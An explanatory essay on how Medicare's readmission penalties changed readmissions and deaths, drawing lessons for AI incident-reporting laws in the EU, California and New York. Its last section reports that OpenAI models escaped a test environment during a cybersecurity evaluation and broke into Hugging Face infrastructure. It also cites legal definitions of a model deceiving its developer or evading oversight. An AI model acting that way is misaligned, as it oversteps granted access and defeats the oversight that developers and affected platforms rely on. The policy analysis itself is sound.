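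The study suggests that likelier causes are advances in treatment and Medicare's payment auditors, who challenged short inpatient stays regardless of diagnosis. In fiscal 2013 the auditors identified $3.65 billion in overpayments, seven times what HRRP took from hospitals in fiscal 2022. Wright and colleagues also argue that relabelling stays to avoid HRRP penalties wouldn't pay, because an observation stay can bring in over 75 percent less than an admission and the average penalty is small. This argument is weaker than their statistics, because a hospital above the penalty threshold should compare the lost income with the added penalty for one more readmission, which can be several times the price of a stay.

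Other evidence also suggests that HRRP had a limited role. An earlier study by Zuckerman and colleagues, which Sabbatini and colleagues discuss, found no correlation within hospitals between falling readmissions and the use of observation stays after discharge. MedPAC reported in 2018 that the program was not associated with a change in overall emergency visits.

Some evidence, however, suggests that doctors became slightly less willing to readmit patients. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) looked at patients in California, Florida and New York who came to an emergency department within 30 days of leaving hospital. Before the penalties, hospitals readmitted 65.8 percent of those whose first stay was for a targeted condition, and 64.8 percent afterwards. The rate for other patients stayed at 59.4 percent. The study estimated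 that the program lowered the rate for targeted conditions by 0.9 percentage points.

About 26 of every 100 patients with targeted conditions made such a visit, so this amounts to roughly a quarter of a readmission per 100 discharges, a small part of the total fall. Among patients whose condition usually calls for admission, the change was concentrated in those with heart failure, and the study found no clear change for heart attack, stroke or severe infection. We would need data on what happened to the heart failure patients to tell whether they should have been admitted.

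Relabelling made the improvement look larger than it was, but HRRP was probably not the main reason for the relabelling. Medicare has a broader measure, excess days in acute care, which counts time in emergency departments and under observation as well as readmissions. CMS is adding a version for diabetes from fiscal 2029. But the measure belongs to a separate program, which cuts payments to hospitals that fail to report quality data, regardless of their results.

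### Who is in the count

Suppose a patient has one hospital stay a year on average, at random times. The chance that another stay begins within 30 days of the last is about 8 percent. If the average falls to 0.8 stays a year, that chance falls to about 6.4 percent. The readmission rate has dropped by a fifth even though care after discharge has not changed.

McWilliams and colleagues tested in 2019 whether falling admissions could explain the national decline in readmissions. They took the hospital admissions of 2009 and deleted some at random until the number per person matched each later year up to 2014, then recalculated the readmission rate and compared it with the real one (Medical Xpress, 2019). According to Harvard Medical School, where several of the researchers work, they concluded that readmissions may have fallen largely because admissions did. This would also explain why readmissions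 fell for conditions that HRRP did not target.

The simulation assumes that the missing admissions are a random sample, which is doubtful. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions per person fell by 9.1 percent for heart failure and 21.9 percent for pneumonia. MedPAC thinks the missing admissions were mainly milder cases, whose absence would push the readmission rate up. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because every readmission is itself an admission, so preventing readmissions reduces admissions.

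Counting readmissions per 1,000 people covered by Medicare avoids the problem of a changing number of admissions. MedPAC found that this rate fell from 4.2 in 2010 to 3.5 in 2017 for heart failure. The fall doesn't show whether discharge care improved, because anything that prevents the first admission also lowers the rate.

Until October 2026, HRRP also left out patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans that covered 29 percent of people on Medicare in 2012 and cover 54 percent now. These plans tend to attract healthier people, and recorded diagnoses do not fully capture the difference. So in a county where many people have joined, those still in traditional Medicare are sicker than their records show, which makes the local hospital's readmissions look too high.

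Chopra, Hoffman and Ryan sorted more than 3,200 hospitals by Medicare Advantage enrolment in their counties to measure how leaving out Medicare Advantage patients affected penalties. They estimate that the omission shifted nearly $300 million a year in penalties between hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*. That is more than half of all HRRP penalties. Comparing hospitals only within their peer groups did not remove the problem.

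This omission can't easily explain why reported readmissions fell, because the national rate should have risen if healthier people were leaving traditional Medicare. The error mainly affected which hospitals paid penalties, so a regulator who looked only at the national trend would have missed it.

Medicare has now partly corrected it. The University of Michigan expected several years to pass before the new data affected penalties, but HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, lists them as part of the program year that began in October 2026. According to the Kansas Hospital Association, CMS did not adopt its proposal to use payment data for Medicare Advantage patients, so the dollar amounts in the penalty formula still come from traditional Medicare.

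CMS expects the larger group of patients to make its measures more reliable and the shorter two-year window to make them more current. Hoffman is less confident. The private plans' data may be incomplete, and the plans record patients' risks differently. Adding their patients nearly doubles the data, but dropping a year offsets some of that gain and may make it harder to tell good care from luck. It is too early to know how much of the $300 million error remains.

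### Would it have happened anyway?

After correcting for the claim form, Ody and colleagues still found that readmission rates for the targeted conditions fell 1.35 percentage points more between the law's passage and the first penalties than they would have on the earlier trend. To test whether HRRP was the cause, they compared these patients with two groups outside the program: patients with other conditions at the same hospitals, and patients with the same conditions at the small rural hospitals that HRRP exempts.

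Whether the program appears to have reduced readmissions depends partly on whether changes are measured in percentage points or proportionally. The targeted patients started with a higher readmission rate. Suppose that their rate falls from 20 to 18 percent while the comparison group's falls from 15 to 13.5. Both rates have fallen by a tenth, but a difference-in-differences study that uses percentage points would count the extra half-point drop as the program's effect. Readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 0.22 percentage points a year more than for other conditions, but Ody and colleagues found no significant difference in proportional terms. They also found no significant difference by either measure when they compared HRRP hospitals with exempt ones.

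Sabbatini and colleagues made a similar comparison with a broader set of exempt hospitals and found that readmissions fell by about half a point more at those hospitals than at HRRP hospitals. Ody and colleagues concluded that HRRP either had no effect or led hospitals to improve care for everyone, in which case the effect was about half as large as earlier studies had suggested. Comparing the groups can't show which is right, because the comparison groups would also have improved if hospitals improved care for everyone.

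Penalized hospitals would improve more than the rest even if penalties had no effect, so comparing the two groups can't by itself show that penalties work. Imagine 1,000 hospitals that give identical care, each with 100 patients who have a 20 percent chance of being readmitted. Through luck alone, the worse half will have a readmission rate of about 23 percent and the better half about 17 percent. If the worse half is penalized, both halves will still average about 20 percent the next year, and the penalized hospitals will seem to have improved by 3 points while the rest got worse.

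This is called *regression to the mean*, and it happens whenever a regulator singles out the worst performers on an indicator that partly reflects luck. The effect is smaller for real hospitals because some differences between them last. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021) cites a study which found that 53 percent of hospitals were penalized in each of the program's first five years. That figure overstates how stable performance was, because consecutive penalties shared two of their three years of data.

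Ziedan and Kaestner used a *regression-kink design*, which can separate the effect of a penalty from regression to the mean. The penalty is zero up to a threshold and then rises steadily. Hospitals' results also move back towards the average as luck evens out, but this movement occurs on both sides of the threshold and changes gradually across it. A sudden bend in later results at the threshold would therefore suggest that the penalty had an effect. The following invented hospitals each have $6 million in pneumonia payments.

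| Past excess ratio | Penalty | Later change in readmission rate if penalties do nothing | Later change if penalties work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | $0 | +0.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 0.98 | $0 | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| 1.00 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.02 | $120,000 | −0.2 points | −0.5 points |
| 1.04 | $240,000 | −0.4 points | −1.0 point |

The changes lie on a straight line if penalties do nothing, but the line becomes steeper at 1.00 if they work. The method assumes that nothing else affecting readmissions changes abruptly at that point.

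Using this design, Ziedan and Kaestner found that HRRP had little effect on readmissions. They also argue that the methods in most earlier studies could not reliably separate the program's effect from other causes. Their result fits the mixed evidence on whether hospitals know how to prevent readmissions. In one review they cite, just under half of 61 interventions produced a statistically significant reduction. About two-thirds of readmissions happen more than a week after discharge, when the hospital has less influence over the patient. By their estimate, only about a fifth of hospitals are in much doubt about whether they will be penalized.

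The design is less able to detect a general response to the threat of penalties. A hospital just below the threshold could easily be above it next year, so it has almost as much reason to act as one just above. If both had improved their discharge planning in 2010, the line would show little or no bend. The finding is strong evidence that larger penalties did not produce larger improvements near the threshold, but it doesn't rule out the system-wide improvement that Ody and colleagues left open.

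MedPAC still holds that HRRP reduced readmissions. Raw rates fell significantly between 2010 and 2017 for all five conditions it examined, even though patients seem to have been getting sicker. Most of the fall came before 2014, which MedPAC attributes partly to hospitals making the easiest improvements first. For heart failure, the raw rate then stayed between 21.3 and 21.6 percent. Gupta also credits the program and estimates that penalties explain two-thirds of the fall.

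MedPAC's evidence that readmissions fell is stronger than its evidence that HRRP caused the fall. Its update relies mostly on trends over time, and its raw rates don't account for the growth of observation stays. Most plausibly, the fall was real but modest, and considerably smaller than reported. HRRP could have caused anywhere from almost none of it to most of it, depending on how much weight one gives to Gupta's estimate.

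### Four questions for any indicator

Someone judging an AI rule can run the same checks on a falling incident count or a rising benchmark score, even if they don't suspect gaming.

1. Did anyone change how they record the indicator, or the information used to adjust it? If so, recalculate the whole series by one method.
2. Did events move into a neighbouring category that the indicator leaves out? Add the categories together and see whether the total improved.
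3. Did the people, products or uses behind the number change? Find out who entered or left the count, and whether those left out differ from those who remain.
4. Would the number have improved without the penalty? Look at the earlier trend and at comparable groups outside the rule, and expect the worst performers to improve somewhat by chance.

Answering these questions requires detailed records. Ody and colleagues could work out the effect of the 2011 form because Medicare had kept every claim, with the diagnoses in their original order. A regulator that kept only each AI company's yearly incident total could not work out the effect of a similar change to its reporting form.

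## Checking for harm the indicator does not record

Patients who die at home without returning to hospital do not count as readmissions, so HRRP could lead to more deaths while its indicator improved. Checking whether it did requires records that play no part in the penalty, such as Medicare's enrolment files, which record members' deaths wherever they occur. But researchers using much the same files have reached conflicting conclusions, mainly because they counted different deaths and used different comparisons.

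### More deaths after discharge

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined 8.3 million Medicare stays for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia between April 2005 and March 2015. The patient left hospital alive in 7.9 million of them. The study split the decade into four 30-month periods: two before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. Having two periods before the law made it possible to measure how fast mortality was already changing. The study also weighted the patients so that each period had a similar mix, as far as the records showed.

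| Change in post-discharge mortality from one period to the next, percentage points | Before the law | After the law passed | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

For pneumonia and heart failure, both later increases were significantly larger than the one before the law. In a group this large, even small percentage increases mean many deaths. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said that if HRRP was responsible, it may have caused 10,000 additional deaths among these patients in the five years after the law passed. Shen's remark appears in *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018), where the HIV advocacy group NATAP reposted much of the study.

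Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted. For pneumonia, deaths without a readmission rose by 0.09 points before the law, then by 0.32 and 0.38 points in the two periods that followed. We would expect this pattern if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. It could also appear if patients who were going to die anyway were no longer readmitted first, but then deaths after a readmission should have fallen by a similar amount, and they rose slightly after the penalties began.

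When Wadhera and colleagues left out hospice patients, deaths after discharge had been falling before the law and rose after it, so a rise in dying patients choosing hospice care at home does not explain the change. They could not rule out that more patients were refusing resuscitation or other life-prolonging treatment, choices that Medicare claims do not routinely record.

The results differ when deaths are counted from admission. Wadhera and colleagues also measured deaths within 45 days of admission, including those during the first stay. The next table adds up the published differences to show how far mortality in the last period was above or below the level expected from the earlier trend.

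| Mortality in the last period compared with the earlier trend, percentage points | Within 30 days of discharge | Within 45 days of admission |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Heart failure | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Heart attack | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The pneumonia increase disappears, but most of the heart failure increase remains. The study tested the changes after the law and after the penalties separately, but did not test these totals. According to its abstract, the start of the penalties was not significantly associated with more deaths within 45 days for any condition. That is correct, but it is less reassuring than it sounds for heart failure, because the increase after the law passed was significant and the further increase after the penalties began narrowly missed significance.

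### How saving patients can raise deaths after discharge

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) helps explain why the pneumonia result depends so much on when the count starts. Across 3.5 million pneumonia stays from 2006 to 2014, the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 5.3 to 4.0 percent. Among those who left alive, the share who died within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.6 to 8.6 percent. For 1,000 patients, these rates work out as follows.

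| | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Die in hospital | 53 | 40 |
| Leave alive | 947 | 960 |
| Die within 30 days of leaving | 72 | 83 |
| Total deaths | 125 | 123 |

Post-discharge mortality rose by a full percentage point, but slightly fewer people died overall. Khera and colleagues found a combined rate of about 13.2 percent in both years. The table gives a lower total because the separate rates exclude slightly different patients, but both totals barely changed.

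Better hospital care could increase the number of deaths after discharge without harming patients. In 2014, 13 more patients per 1,000 left the hospital alive than in 2006. These patients would have been among the sickest, so many might have died soon after going home. Their deaths would count as post-discharge deaths, even though the hospital had extended their lives by days or weeks.

This explanation alone would account for the roughly 11 additional deaths after discharge only if more than four in five of the extra survivors died within a month. If only half of them had, post-discharge mortality would have risen to about 8.2 percent instead of 8.6. The figures are easier to explain if hospitals were also sending dying patients home sooner, which would change where people died without saving anyone. Pneumonia stays did get shorter over these years.

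The flat total does not show that the program was harmless, either. If the 13 extra survivors had faced only the ordinary 7.6 percent risk of dying after discharge, one of them would have died, and total deaths would have fallen to about 113 per 1,000. The actual figure was 123. The total would be the same whether hospitals had merely postponed or moved those ten deaths, or worse care after discharge had caused ten new ones that offset the progress inside hospitals.

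Neither way of counting deaths is therefore reliable on its own. Post-discharge mortality covers the weeks in which HRRP discourages hospitals from readmitting patients, but the group it covers changes when more people survive their stay. Counting from admission avoids that problem but includes deaths during the first stay, which the penalty was less likely to affect. The admitted group was also changing, because hospitals were treating more of the milder cases without admitting them.

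The same arithmetic explains much less of the rise in deaths after discharge among heart failure patients. In-hospital deaths fell from 4.3 to 3.5 percent, while deaths after discharge rose from 7.4 to 9.2 percent. Per 1,000 patients, 8 more survived their hospital stay, but 18 more died after discharge. Even if all 8 extra survivors had died within a month, that would leave 10 deaths unexplained. Either the patients were sicker or their care had changed.

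### Whether the trend changed with the program

If HRRP raised deaths, mortality should have started rising faster after the law passed. Khera and colleagues tested this with an interrupted time series of monthly rates, adjusted for recorded illness, and looked for changes in slope in April 2010 and October 2012. Readmissions for all three conditions began falling sharply after the law passed. The slope of post-discharge mortality did not change significantly at either date. For pneumonia, mortality rose by 0.005 percentage points a month before the law, was almost flat after it passed, and rose by 0.004 points a month under the penalties. They concluded that the increase in deaths had begun years too early for HRRP to have caused it.

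That conclusion is better supported for pneumonia than for heart failure. The law could have sped up the rise in pneumonia deaths by at most 0.002 points a month, the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, which adds up to 0.06 points before the penalties began. The data are less informative about the penalties themselves and do not rule out an extra increase of almost half a point by the end of 2014. For heart failure, the estimated monthly increase in deaths went from 0.004 to 0.010 points after the law passed. This change was not significant, but the confidence interval includes an acceleration that would add 0.45 points by October 2012. Wadhera and colleagues found an excess of about half that size over those months, so the two heart failure results are compatible.

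The studies do conflict on pneumonia, partly over how fast deaths were rising beforehand. A slope of 0.005 points a month implies an increase of about 0.15 points between the first two periods that Wadhera and colleagues used, but they found 0.04. Using 0.15 as the baseline would reduce the excess from 0.22 to 0.11 points for the period after the law, and from 0.40 to 0.29 points for the period after the penalties.

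The size of the increase also depends on how a study corrects for illness. The raw pneumonia figures rose by a full point between 2006 and 2014. The adjusted slopes that Khera and colleagues report add up to only about a third of a point, while the weighted changes in the other study add up to about 0.7 over a similar span. The stronger correction is right if patients were sicker, but it hides part of a real increase if hospitals were just recording more of patients' illnesses, as the longer claim form allowed from 2011.

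*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) adjusted for no more than nine recorded illnesses per patient, which should limit this problem. Using 6.5 million discharges, it projected the trend from 2007 to early 2010 forward and compared it with actual deaths after the penalties began. Pneumonia deaths were close to the projection, 0.05 points above it for white patients and 0.48 below it for Black patients, and neither difference was significant. Heart failure deaths among white patients were clearly above the projection, by 0.67 points. These results make the pneumonia warning look weaker and the heart failure warning stronger, but they assume that a trend of just over three years would have continued for several more.

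### The heart failure warning

The concern about heart failure dates from 2017, when researchers including the cardiologist Ankur Gupta (not the economist Atul Gupta, whose work appears below) published a study of hospitals in a voluntary American Heart Association registry. It covered 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 hospitals, according to Medical Xpress (2017). OR Manager, a trade publication for surgical managers, reported that readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0 to 18.4 percent, while deaths rose from 7.2 to 8.6 percent within 30 days of discharge and from 31.3 to 36.3 percent within a year.

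A five-point increase in one-year mortality would be very serious if HRRP had caused it. But the study compared earlier patients with later ones at hospitals that had chosen to take part, and MedPAC's *The effects of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) points out that hospice use among the study's patients doubled between 2010 and 2014. When the registry researchers excluded hospice patients, the 30-day increase was no longer statistically significant, and the one-year increase got smaller but remained. MedPAC also finds it hard to see why a penalty for readmissions within 30 days would do more damage over a year than over a month.

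A 2022 review, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, describes a study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi of 124,287 records of heart failure patients. The study found that deaths increased significantly in the penalty phase, after adjustment for risk. This supports the pattern in the registry study, but another before-and-after comparison does little to show what caused the increase.

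MedPAC analyzed deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge from 2010 to 2016. The raw death rate rose for heart failure but fell for pneumonia and heart attack. After risk adjustment, it fell for all three. MedPAC's case that HRRP did not raise heart failure deaths therefore depends on patients actually having become sicker.

There are reasons to believe that admitted patients had become sicker. Hospitals were admitting fewer of the milder cases, and the heart failure patients admitted in 2016 used intensive care more and had higher risk scores based on the previous year's diagnoses. More complete recording of diagnoses could have raised the scores, but not the use of intensive care. This evidence does not show that risk adjustment corrected for the change by the right amount.

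MedPAC's pneumonia results may differ from those of other studies partly because it used Medicare's broader definition of pneumonia, which includes pneumonia with sepsis. Hospitals had begun to classify some of their sickest pneumonia patients under sepsis or respiratory failure. Wadhera and colleagues argue that this would have left healthier people in the narrower pneumonia group, so hidden illness is a less likely explanation for the increase in mortality they found there. Using the broader group avoids much of the effect of this reclassification, and raw mortality in that group fell.

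### Comparing hospitals by their risk of a penalty

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of HRRP from those of other changes around the same time. For example, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing also started in 2012 and soon began to reward hospitals for keeping patients with the same three conditions alive. Gupta, the economist, tried to isolate HRRP's effect with a form of difference-in-differences that compares hospitals facing different risks of a readmission penalty.

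Actual penalties would be a poor basis for that comparison because of regression to the mean. Gupta instead predicted each hospital's risk from its patients and performance in 2006 and 2007, before the law existed. This is an *instrumental variable*: something that changes how exposed a hospital is to the penalty but has no other connection to the later change in deaths. The calculation divides one difference by another:

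**effect of certain penalty = difference in the change in mortality ÷ difference in the chance of a penalty**

Suppose that hospitals with high readmissions in 2006 and 2007 have an 80 percent chance of a penalty and the rest have a 30 percent chance. After HRRP begins, heart attack mortality falls by 1.0 percentage point in the first group and by 0.8 points in the second. Dividing the extra fall of 0.2 points by the 0.5 difference in risk gives the estimated effect of going from no risk to a certain penalty, a fall of 0.4 points. Gupta's model uses a continuous range of risks and controls for patients' characteristics, but the idea is the same.

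In Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, a blog post written before the paper came out, Gupta reported that heart attack deaths fell by about 0.45 points within 30 days and 1.3 points within a year. The 30-day result was only weakly significant, and there was no meaningful effect for pneumonia or heart failure. These figures include deaths in hospital, so they are not distorted by patients who survive their stay but die soon afterwards. The published abstract also reports that heart attack mortality fell.

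This design would show no effect if every hospital reacted to the program in the same way, whatever its own risk, because the comparison subtracts any shared reaction. It also assumes that mortality at high-risk and low-risk hospitals would have changed in parallel without the program.

Gupta used the same approach to work out why the registry study had found so much harm. When Gupta applied the registry study's method to a national sample of Medicare patients, the one-year death rate after discharge for heart failure rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5 in the registry study. Gupta also drew 500 random samples of about 450 hospitals each to see how much the choice of hospitals could affect the result. Most samples showed an increase of between 2.5 and 4 points. Including deaths in hospital lowered the national increase to 2.8 points.

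Most of the increase thus remained until the comparison group changed. Heart failure deaths rose slightly less at the hospitals with the highest risk of a penalty than at the others, and the difference was not significant. Deaths also rose, though by less, among patients with conditions that HRRP did not cover. Both results suggest a broader cause, such as healthier people moving to Medicare Advantage.

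Gupta's estimates rule out an increase of more than 0.4 points in heart failure deaths within 30 days, even at hospitals certain to be penalized. The registry study's 1.4-point increase is well above that limit, but an increase of 0.2 or 0.3 points is within it. Wadhera and colleagues found a departure of about that size after the law passed and again after the penalties began.

In the same paper, Gupta also compared patients with the penalized conditions to patients with unrelated ones, ignoring each hospital's risk, and here heart failure deaths did increase significantly. This comparison would pick up a reaction shared by all hospitals, but its estimate of HRRP's effect would also include anything else that made heart failure patients sicker than other patients, such as auditors discouraging short stays. The estimated increase was small enough to fall within the uncertainty of the main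 estimate.

Gupta attributes about half of the fall in readmissions to better care and the rest to hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. This selectivity could have harmed some patients. An earlier version of the paper reported "suggestive evidence of harm" to the patients affected, though the published abstract does not mention it. Even if those patients were harmed, better care for others could have kept the average death rate from rising.

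### Did more people die where readmissions fell most?

If avoiding readmissions kills patients, deaths should rise most at the hospitals that cut readmissions most. For heart failure, MedPAC found a correlation of only 0.066 between changes in readmissions and changes in mortality, so one explains less than half a percent of the variation in the other. The correlation was positive, so hospitals that reduced readmissions more also tended, very slightly, to reduce deaths more. Dharmarajan and colleagues had found exactly the same correlation in 2017, using different years and a different measure of mortality.

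This is evidence against a large and simple trade-off, but it can miss harm in two ways. First, a hospital might prevent ten readmissions through better follow-up but refuse two patients who needed a bed, and the lives saved by the follow-up could offset the deaths caused by the refusals in its overall death rate. Second, a hospital might discourage readmissions clumsily, harming some patients without lowering its readmission rate, so the harm would not contribute to a correlation between falling readmissions and rising deaths.

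Comparing Black and white patients is another way to check for harm. Black patients went to penalized hospitals more often, and many had less money and poorer access to a doctor outside hospital, so they were likely to suffer more if the program was keeping out people who needed care. Huckfeldt and colleagues found that heart failure readmissions fell by 1.55 points more among Black patients than among white patients at the same hospitals. But of the two groups, only white patients had deaths significantly above the earlier trend.

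That is the opposite of what we would expect if fewer readmissions were causing the deaths. The evidence is imprecise because the Black group was much smaller, and an increase of almost a full point would still fit the data. Among white heart failure patients, deaths were 0.71 points above the projection at penalized hospitals and 0.55 points above it at other hospitals. The second figure was not significant, but the two are too close to suggest that penalties affected deaths. Among Black heart attack patients, deaths fell 1.52 points below the projection, although readmissions changed in much the same way as they did for white patients, so deaths and readmissions seem to have had largely separate causes.

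A more direct approach is to follow patients who came back to the hospital and were treated without being readmitted, as Khera and colleagues did in a 2020 *BMJ* study. Heart failure deaths had risen among patients who received no hospital care after discharge, but not among those treated in an emergency department or observation unit and then sent home. This counts against the idea that doctors were sending away large numbers of patients who then died, but it does not explain why the other patients never came back. Some may have chosen to die at home, while others may have had advice or follow-up care that discouraged them from returning.

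### Why the studies disagree

The main results line up fairly well once we separate them by the deaths counted and the comparison used.

| Study | Deaths counted | Compared with | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhera and colleagues | Within 30 days of discharge | Change before the law | Rose | Rose |
| Wadhera and colleagues | Within 45 days of admission | Change before the law | No significant change | Rose after the law passed |
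| Khera and colleagues | Within 30 days of discharge | Monthly trend before the law | No significant change | No significant change |
| Huckfeldt and colleagues | Within 30 days of discharge | Projection of the earlier trend | No significant change | Rose among white patients |
| MedPAC | In hospital or within 30 days of leaving | Adjusted rate in 2010 | Fell | Fell |
| Gupta | Within 30 days or a year, including in hospital | Hospitals less likely to be penalized | No meaningful effect | No meaningful effect |

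The increase in pneumonia deaths depends mainly on starting the count at discharge, because it disappears when the count starts at admission. A steeper earlier trend, like the one Khera and colleagues found, would remove only about a third of the increase. HRRP may still have harmed some pneumonia patients, but the national figures give little reason to think it raised their overall death rate.

The evidence of harm is harder to dismiss for heart failure. In two of the three studies that compared patients with an earlier trend, deaths rose faster than before, and the third could not rule this out. The increase remains when deaths in hospital are counted. It mostly disappears in comparisons between hospitals, which are better suited to finding the effect of a penalty but cannot detect a response that all hospitals shared. The most likely explanation is that hospitals were admitting sicker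 heart failure patients for reasons that had little to do with HRRP, though the program may have contributed slightly.

*Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon*, a paper from December 2024, still describes considerable debate about deaths under HRRP. The existing studies can rule out an increase in deaths as large as the registry figures suggested, but they could easily miss a smaller one. Medicare paid for about 320,000 heart failure stays a year in the decade that Wadhera and colleagues examined. If HRRP had raised mortality by 0.2 percentage points, an effect too small for most of these methods to detect, about 640 more people would have died each year.

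## Finding what AI rules penalise

A hospital can use the HRRP formula to estimate what one more readmission will cost. AI developers can't make a similar estimate for incidents, because the main AI laws base fines on failing to report rather than on the number of incidents. The closest equivalents to HRRP are rules under which a company's permission to operate depends on its results, such as China's standard for chatbots and, to some extent, permits for driverless cars.

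### Laws on reporting incidents

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). General-purpose AI means models that can do many tasks, like the ones behind chatbots. California and New York have since passed their own laws, and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal bill in June 2026.

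| Rule | Indicator | Who reports | What triggers the penalty | Does a lower number reduce the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | Failing to track, document or report incidents: up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | The system's provider | Failing to report: each member state sets the penalty | No |
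| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models | Failure to report by a large developer: up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models | Failure to report by a large developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Federal AI Incident Reporting Act (bill only) | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Developers chosen by the Secretary of Commerce | Failing to report: up to $2 million per violation per day | No |

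*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", so a provider that avoids looking for incidents is also in breach. The fines became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

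Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The law firm Freshfields explains that serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an incident counts even if the AI system's link to the harm is indirect. For example, if a system gives a wrong medical analysis and a patient is harmed after a doctor acts on it, the system's provider has to report the incident, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

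However, Article 73 has little to apply to yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it relies on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed sections.

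The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost identical definitions, but the legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A Californian developer could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident because it was still investigating, an excuse that would be harder to use in New York.

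The fines in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but they face no civil penalty under either act if they don't. The maximum fine in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of the California bill allowed fines of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1427* (2026) sets New York's higher maximum for repeat violations.

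California and New York also fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, which they must publish to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, they can reduce their risk of a fine by promising less. New York leaves slightly less room for this because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject on a list, while in California it need only describe how the developer "approaches" them.

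The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It is still worth reading because what developers would have to report differs so much from what the state laws require.

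### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing information about such incidents.

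California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death or injury, and nothing in the accounts of the Hugging Face breach suggests either. The definition covers model theft or tampering that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The breach would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

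OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the law required this but may not cover future cases. The duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market. But OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test and affects real systems.

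The exemption could work like the rule that observation stays do not count as readmissions. If incidents with unreleased models do not have to be reported, a developer could report fewer incidents by keeping its riskiest models in-house for longer, even if those models caused just as much damage.

The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly be reportable under the federal bill, which covers models that gain unauthorized access to systems or evade human oversight, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill also covers near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, and the discovery that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A developer that ran more tests for dangerous capabilities would therefore probably have more to report.

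### How far the comparison with HRRP holds

These laws penalize developers for failing to report events, not for reporting many, which considerably weakens the comparison with HRRP. A hospital above the HRRP penalty threshold saves money by lowering its readmissions, however it does so. The reporting laws, taken alone, give a developer no reason to want a lower count. If it is unsure whether an event qualifies, reporting it is safest. A large enough fine could even lead developers to file trivial reports to protect themselves, so the count might rise after a law took effect without any increase in harm.

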